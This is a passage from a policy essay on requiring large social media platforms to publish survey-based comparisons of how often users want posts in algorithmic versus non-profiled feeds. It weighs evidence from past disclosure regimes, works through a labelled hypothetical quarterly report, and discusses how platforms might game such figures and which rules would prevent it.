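The cooking report fails the first three. A demand for X's full ranking code might pass the first three but would fail the last, because a survey would answer the question without the code. A comparison of how often people want the posts in each of two feeds meets all four.

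Other disclosure requirements would also meet these conditions, such as a report on whether videos stop appearing after someone presses "not interested". The conditions rightly don't limit governments to one statistic. In the United States, a disclosure law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, even if the required disclosure is reasonable.

### Could someone else do the measuring?

Platforms have the posts, the scores and the users, so they can make comparisons that outsiders can only approximate. Much of what the public knows about surveys in ranking also comes from insiders. People from LinkedIn and Pinterest were among the co-authors of the main paper on the subject, as Tech Policy Press noted when it interviewed two of the paper's co-authors.

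Governments can collect some evidence without data from the platforms. Moehring and colleagues note that regulators in Britain and Australia already run regular surveys of people's experiences online. These surveys can compare services and show whether people regret the time they spend on them. But they depend on memory, and few people could say days later what share of the posts they saw were ones they had wanted. The surveys are more useful as a check on what platforms report. If a platform reports happier users every quarter while the national survey shows the opposite, someone should investigate the discrepancy.

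Companies also have a reason to keep bad results private. Moehring and colleagues describe a Meta survey that asked minors about experiences such as hate speech and unwanted sexual advances. The public learned the results only through a lawsuit by state attorneys general.

### Does publishing a number change anything?

No platform has had to publish a preference gap, so the evidence comes from other disclosures. Supporters of disclosure have often cited the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County restaurants began displaying in 1998. Researchers credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, and nearly 30 places around the world later adopted their own.

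That result was probably a mistake. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected data covering many more years and found that one of California's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so admissions there were falling anyway. They also applied the original method to nearby counties that had not introduced grades and found the same "effect". They did not re-examine two other findings, that grading raised inspection scores and that customers responded to the grades.

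The scores may also be unreliable. According to the Transparency Policy Project, some evidence suggests that inspectors became more lenient over time, and research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Ho and colleagues cite research that found report cards led patients to choose better nursing homes, but only slightly. Report cards on heart surgery may have done harm, because hospitals could improve their figures by choosing their patients. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, two prominent critics discussed in *Health Care Quality Reporting* (2016), argue that mandated disclosure "routinely fails" but accept that it has sometimes helped people identify better hospitals.

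Car safety is a more encouraging case. The American Prospect reports that manufacturers made vehicles more stable after Congress required a rollover rating on the sticker of every new car, where buyers saw it as they were deciding what to buy. But the same article credits the Los Angeles grades with reducing hospital admissions, so it may overstate the effect of the rollover ratings too.

A platform could put its survey result next to the switch between its two feeds, where users would see it when choosing a feed. But few people use such switches, and the result would probably influence engineers, journalists and regulators more than users.

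#### When platforms know what the test is

The closest example from social media is discouraging. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes internal documents about the Ad Library, Meta's public database of advertisements. Japanese regulators were searching it to see how well Meta dealt with scams. Meta's staff identified the most common search terms for scam advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent results. They soon reported finding none for four days in a row.

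The deleted advertisements also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram, so some users were better off. But the search results that regulators relied on improved more than the service did. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the practice wasn't misleading, because fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platform. That's true of the advertisements Meta deleted, but the cleaned-up search results still weren't a fair sample of the advertisements that remained.

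Japan did not go on to require the identity checks that Meta had feared, but Taiwan did. In Meta's own tests in markets with such checks, scam advertisements fell immediately by as much as 29%. A direct order to act may therefore do more than disclosure. For ranking, however, such an order would have to specify what a good feed is, and a government that hasn't seen any measurements would struggle to do that.

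Disclosure has already helped regulators in one case. In its DSA risk assessments, TikTok identified some of the problems that the European Commission later accused it of failing to address. It isn't yet clear whether the case will improve users' feeds.

The evidence supports a modest version of the fourth premise. Publishing the gap would probably change what companies measure and what regulators ask about. Whether users would get better feeds is uncertain and would depend heavily on how hard the published figure was to manipulate.

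### Which disclosure would reveal the most?

| Duty | What readers would learn | What they still wouldn't know | How a platform could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the signals and weights | Which behaviours count most | Whether people want the resulting posts | Rescale a signal so that its weight looks small |
| State the objective | What the company says it is aiming for | Whether it succeeds | Choose a goal as vague as "value" |
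| Publish survey results for two feeds | How often people want the posts in each | Why the results differ | Choose whom to ask, or neglect one feed |
| Publish results of year-long experiments | What a year of changes did to users | Which change was responsible, and how large the gap is | Let the old version deteriorate |
| Give data to auditors | Only what the auditors may publish | Most of the details | Define the auditors' task narrowly |

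#### Signals and weights

*Better Feeds* proposes that platforms list every input to their ranking and sort the weights into four groups by size. This would improve on current practice. Moehring and colleagues found that only TikTok and Snap disclosed anything about how they weight signals, and both said that engagement signals count most.

A platform can easily disguise a signal's weight by changing the unit in which it measures the signal. Suppose it gives each minute of predicted viewing a weight of 3. If it measures viewing in seconds instead, a weight of 0.05 produces the same ranking, because 60 × 0.05 = 3. To prevent this, Moehring and colleagues would multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal. If predicted viewing has a standard deviation of one minute, the result is 3 in both units (3 × 1 in minutes and 0.05 × 60 in seconds).

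Sorting weights into four groups protects trade secrets but loses detail, since two weights in the top group could still be very different. Some systems have no simple list of weights because a neural network scores each post directly. For these systems, Moehring and colleagues propose that the platform explain what it trained the network to reward.

Published weights can still be useful to users. When Twitter released its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that "not interested" carried a high weight, so it was worth users' while to press it. But readers can focus on the wrong detail. According to Fortune (2023), labels in the code such as "author_is_democrat" and "author_is_elon" alarmed journalists and programmers, although the technology executive Anil Dash thought the explanation was probably boring.

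#### The objective

A duty could instead require a platform to state the purpose of its ranking. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, sort possible purposes into sixteen categories. One is independent advice, their benchmark. The others include creating space for advertisements, learning users' preferences, keeping people engaged, influencing society and protecting users from harm. They also conclude that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, restricts some ranking choices but does not regulate recommendation power as such.

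Franck and Peitz identify an "inferential gap" between a system's design and its objective. For example, a platform might move friends' posts up the feed to make people happier, to stop them leaving for a rival, or to learn more about their friendships. An outsider who sees only the change can't tell which, so the company could give the most flattering explanation.

*Better Feeds* makes the more practical proposal that companies publish the measures they use to judge the teams that design the ranking. Learning that engineers earn bonuses for increasing viewing time would tell the public more about a company's priorities than a mission statement does. Because a company could publish one list of measures and use another internally, Moehring and colleagues want auditors to check. They would also let companies withhold a target that would reveal an unreleased product.

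#### Experiments

The most ambitious proposal in *Better Feeds* is a compulsory "holdout" experiment. Each year, the platform would pick a random group of users and leave their feed unchanged for at least 12 months, except for changes that only reduce immediate harm. It would then publish how the group compared with everyone else on measures including survey answers and how many people still used the service.

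A year is long enough to catch changes that look bad at first but help later, or the reverse. The company wouldn't have to reveal which changes it had made. It could cheat by not updating the models that serve the frozen group, which would make the new feed look good by comparison. The proposal therefore includes a yearly independent audit.

However, this experiment compares this year's feed with last year's, so it measures whether the feed is getting better or worse. If users wanted 48% of the posts in both years, the published difference would be zero, even if they would have wanted 60% under another ranking. Only a comparison with another kind of feed can reveal the gap.

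*Better Feeds* also lets platforms decide how to measure "long-term value", and it accepts daily use as one possible measure. A company could then report an engagement signal as evidence that people are getting what they want. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds*, which turns the proposals into draft legislation, narrows the choice of measures by defining long-term value through preferences that users have expressed, for example in surveys or settings.

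Lawmakers have introduced versions of the Knight-Georgetown Institute's full model bill in Minnesota and Illinois, and parts of it in Alabama, according to the institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI’s Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*. The Minnesota bills go beyond disclosure and would require platforms to design their default feeds to serve users' long-term interests. Budzinski and Stöhr (2025), in *Regulating recommender systems*, give a reason to start with disclosure. They find that heavier intervention often reduces competition and content variety, and they favour addressing specific problems such as secrecy.

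#### Data for auditors

Auditors with access to a platform's records could check any of these disclosures and see details that would be unsafe to publish. But without a published figure, the public would have only the auditors' opinion and no measurement. Auditor access therefore works better as a check on published figures than as a replacement for them.

The survey comparison answers the question raised by the audits and reveals the least about how the system works. Results from holdout experiments would also be useful because they can show whether a year of changes has left users more or less satisfied.

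### A specimen disclosure

*The Political Economy of Transparency* defines a transparency system as one that requires organisations to publish comparable factual information and update it regularly. The following quarterly report, in which the platform and all figures are hypothetical, would fit that definition.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Question | "Do you want to see posts like this in your feed?" |
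| People invited | 400,000, chosen at random from everyone who used the service that quarter |
| People who answered | 8,000, a response rate of 2% |
| Posts rated | Five from each feed per person, shuffled and unlabelled |
| Default feed, rated "want to see" | 48%, ±0.7 points |
| Non-profiled feed, rated "want to see" | 51%, ±0.7 points |
| Default minus non-profiled | −3 points, ±0.6 |

The non-profiled feed contains the newest posts from accounts the user follows, with the same spam removed as in the default feed. The platform generates both feeds for every participant, so the result doesn't depend on which feed they normally use.

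Each feed gets 40,000 ratings. If one person's ratings have a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times what it would be for independent ratings. The margin for the default feed is:

1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 × 1.8 ÷ 40,000) = 0.0066, or about 0.7 points

The margin for the difference is slightly smaller because the same people rate both feeds.

These margins account only for sampling error, and the low response rate is a bigger problem. If the 98% who didn't answer liked both feeds equally, the true difference would be 0.06 points. The platform should pay a random group of people who ignored the survey to answer it, and publish their results separately. With 1,200 answers, the margin for the difference would be about 1.6 points, which is small enough to distinguish a gap of 3 points from none.

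The breakdown by topic gives the platform something to work on.

| Topic | Share of default feed | Wanted in default feed | Share of non-profiled feed | Wanted in non-profiled feed | Difference in wanted posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and family | 15% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 0 (±1.7) |
| Politics | 25% | 36% | 20% | 45% | −9 (±1.6) |
| Everything else | 60% | 50% | 50% | 48% | +2 (±1.1) |

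The default feed rates slightly higher than the non-profiled feed on every topic except friends and politics, and much lower on politics. It also shows half as many posts from friends, the kind people like most. If it kept its own mix of topics but matched the non-profiled feed's rating on each one, people would want 49% of its posts. So about one percentage point of the gap comes from which posts the ranking picks within each topic, and about two come from the mix. Showing more posts from friends might help this platform more than choosing better political posts.

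#### Asking only the people who stay

A platform could make this result look better by surveying only people who have been scrolling for ten minutes. Suppose half of the users usually stay that long, and they want 54% of the posts in the default feed and 52% of those in the non-profiled one. The other half want 42% and 50%. Across all users, the figures are 48% and 51%, so the default feed is three points worse. But if the platform surveys only the people who stay, it can report that the default feed is two points better.

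A rule would stop this if it required platforms to draw the survey sample at random from everyone who used the service that quarter, and to invite each person when they next open the app. An auditor could compare the invitations with the full list of users. The platform should also report response rates for light and heavy users, because people who are bored with an app may ignore its surveys.

#### Letting the other feed decay

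The second trick is to neglect the non-profiled feed. If the platform stops removing duplicates and spam from that feed, its rating might fall from 51% to 45%. The default feed, still rated 48%, would go from 3 points behind to 3 points ahead, and the company could announce a big improvement without having improved either feed.

Under this rule, both feeds must get the same spam filters, repairs and updates, and an auditor must be able to check that they do. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's draft clauses already forbid platforms from degrading a service in response to a legal requirement to offer a choice of feeds. Publishing both percentages every quarter, not just the difference between them, would also make a sudden fall in the non-profiled feed's percentage easy to see.

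### What would it cost?

The survey itself would be cheap for a very large platform. Inviting 400,000 people would involve fewer than one in 100 users of a service with 45 million. If each rating takes five seconds, the 8,000 people who answer would spend about 111 hours in total. Most of the money would go to preparing the second feed, paying people for the follow-up survey and hiring an auditor. A small company might struggle to afford this, which is a good reason to limit the duty to the largest platforms.

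The trade secrecy objection is as weak here as it was for the ratings statistic considered under United States law. A competitor could also learn from the topic breakdown roughly what share of the feed is about politics, but it could estimate that with test accounts.

Publishing exact weights would help people who want to manipulate the ranking, although some will try with much less information. After X published new code without its weights in January 2026, users rushed to post advice on how to exploit it, according to *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026). One such post had more than 350,000 views. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release couldn't support the conclusions in these posts. A survey result would be even less useful for manipulation. Finding out that users want only 36% of political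 posts would show people that the feed has a problem without showing them how to get a post to the top of it.

Secrecy also harms honest creators. France had more than 150,000 professional content creators in 2024, and its competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, called in *Online video content creation* (2026) for platforms to be more transparent with them.

The most serious drawback is that a platform might try to improve its reported number in ways that harm its users or the public, for example by dropping unwelcome corrections like those in the earlier flood example. The incentive would be small for rare posts. Suppose corrections make up 1% of the default feed and people want only 20% of them. Replacing them with average posts would raise the overall rating by about 0.3 points, which is less than the margin of error. Reporting corrections and emergency information separately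 would remove this small incentive too.

Political news is harder to protect, because there is much more of it. In the specimen, the platform could gain more than three points by replacing every political post in the default feed with posts from the "everything else" category. Users might be pleased, but they would be less informed as voters. The topic breakdown would at least show the change, since the share of political posts would fall from 25% to zero. A law could not forbid the change without telling platforms how much politics to show, so anyone who supports disclosure has to accept some risk of a blander feed.

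That risk would be harder to justify on a platform that had no gap. If the default feed matched or beat the non-profiled one in eight consecutive quarterly surveys, overall and on each main topic, the regulator could reduce the duty to one survey a year. It could restore the quarterly surveys after a major change to the ranking.
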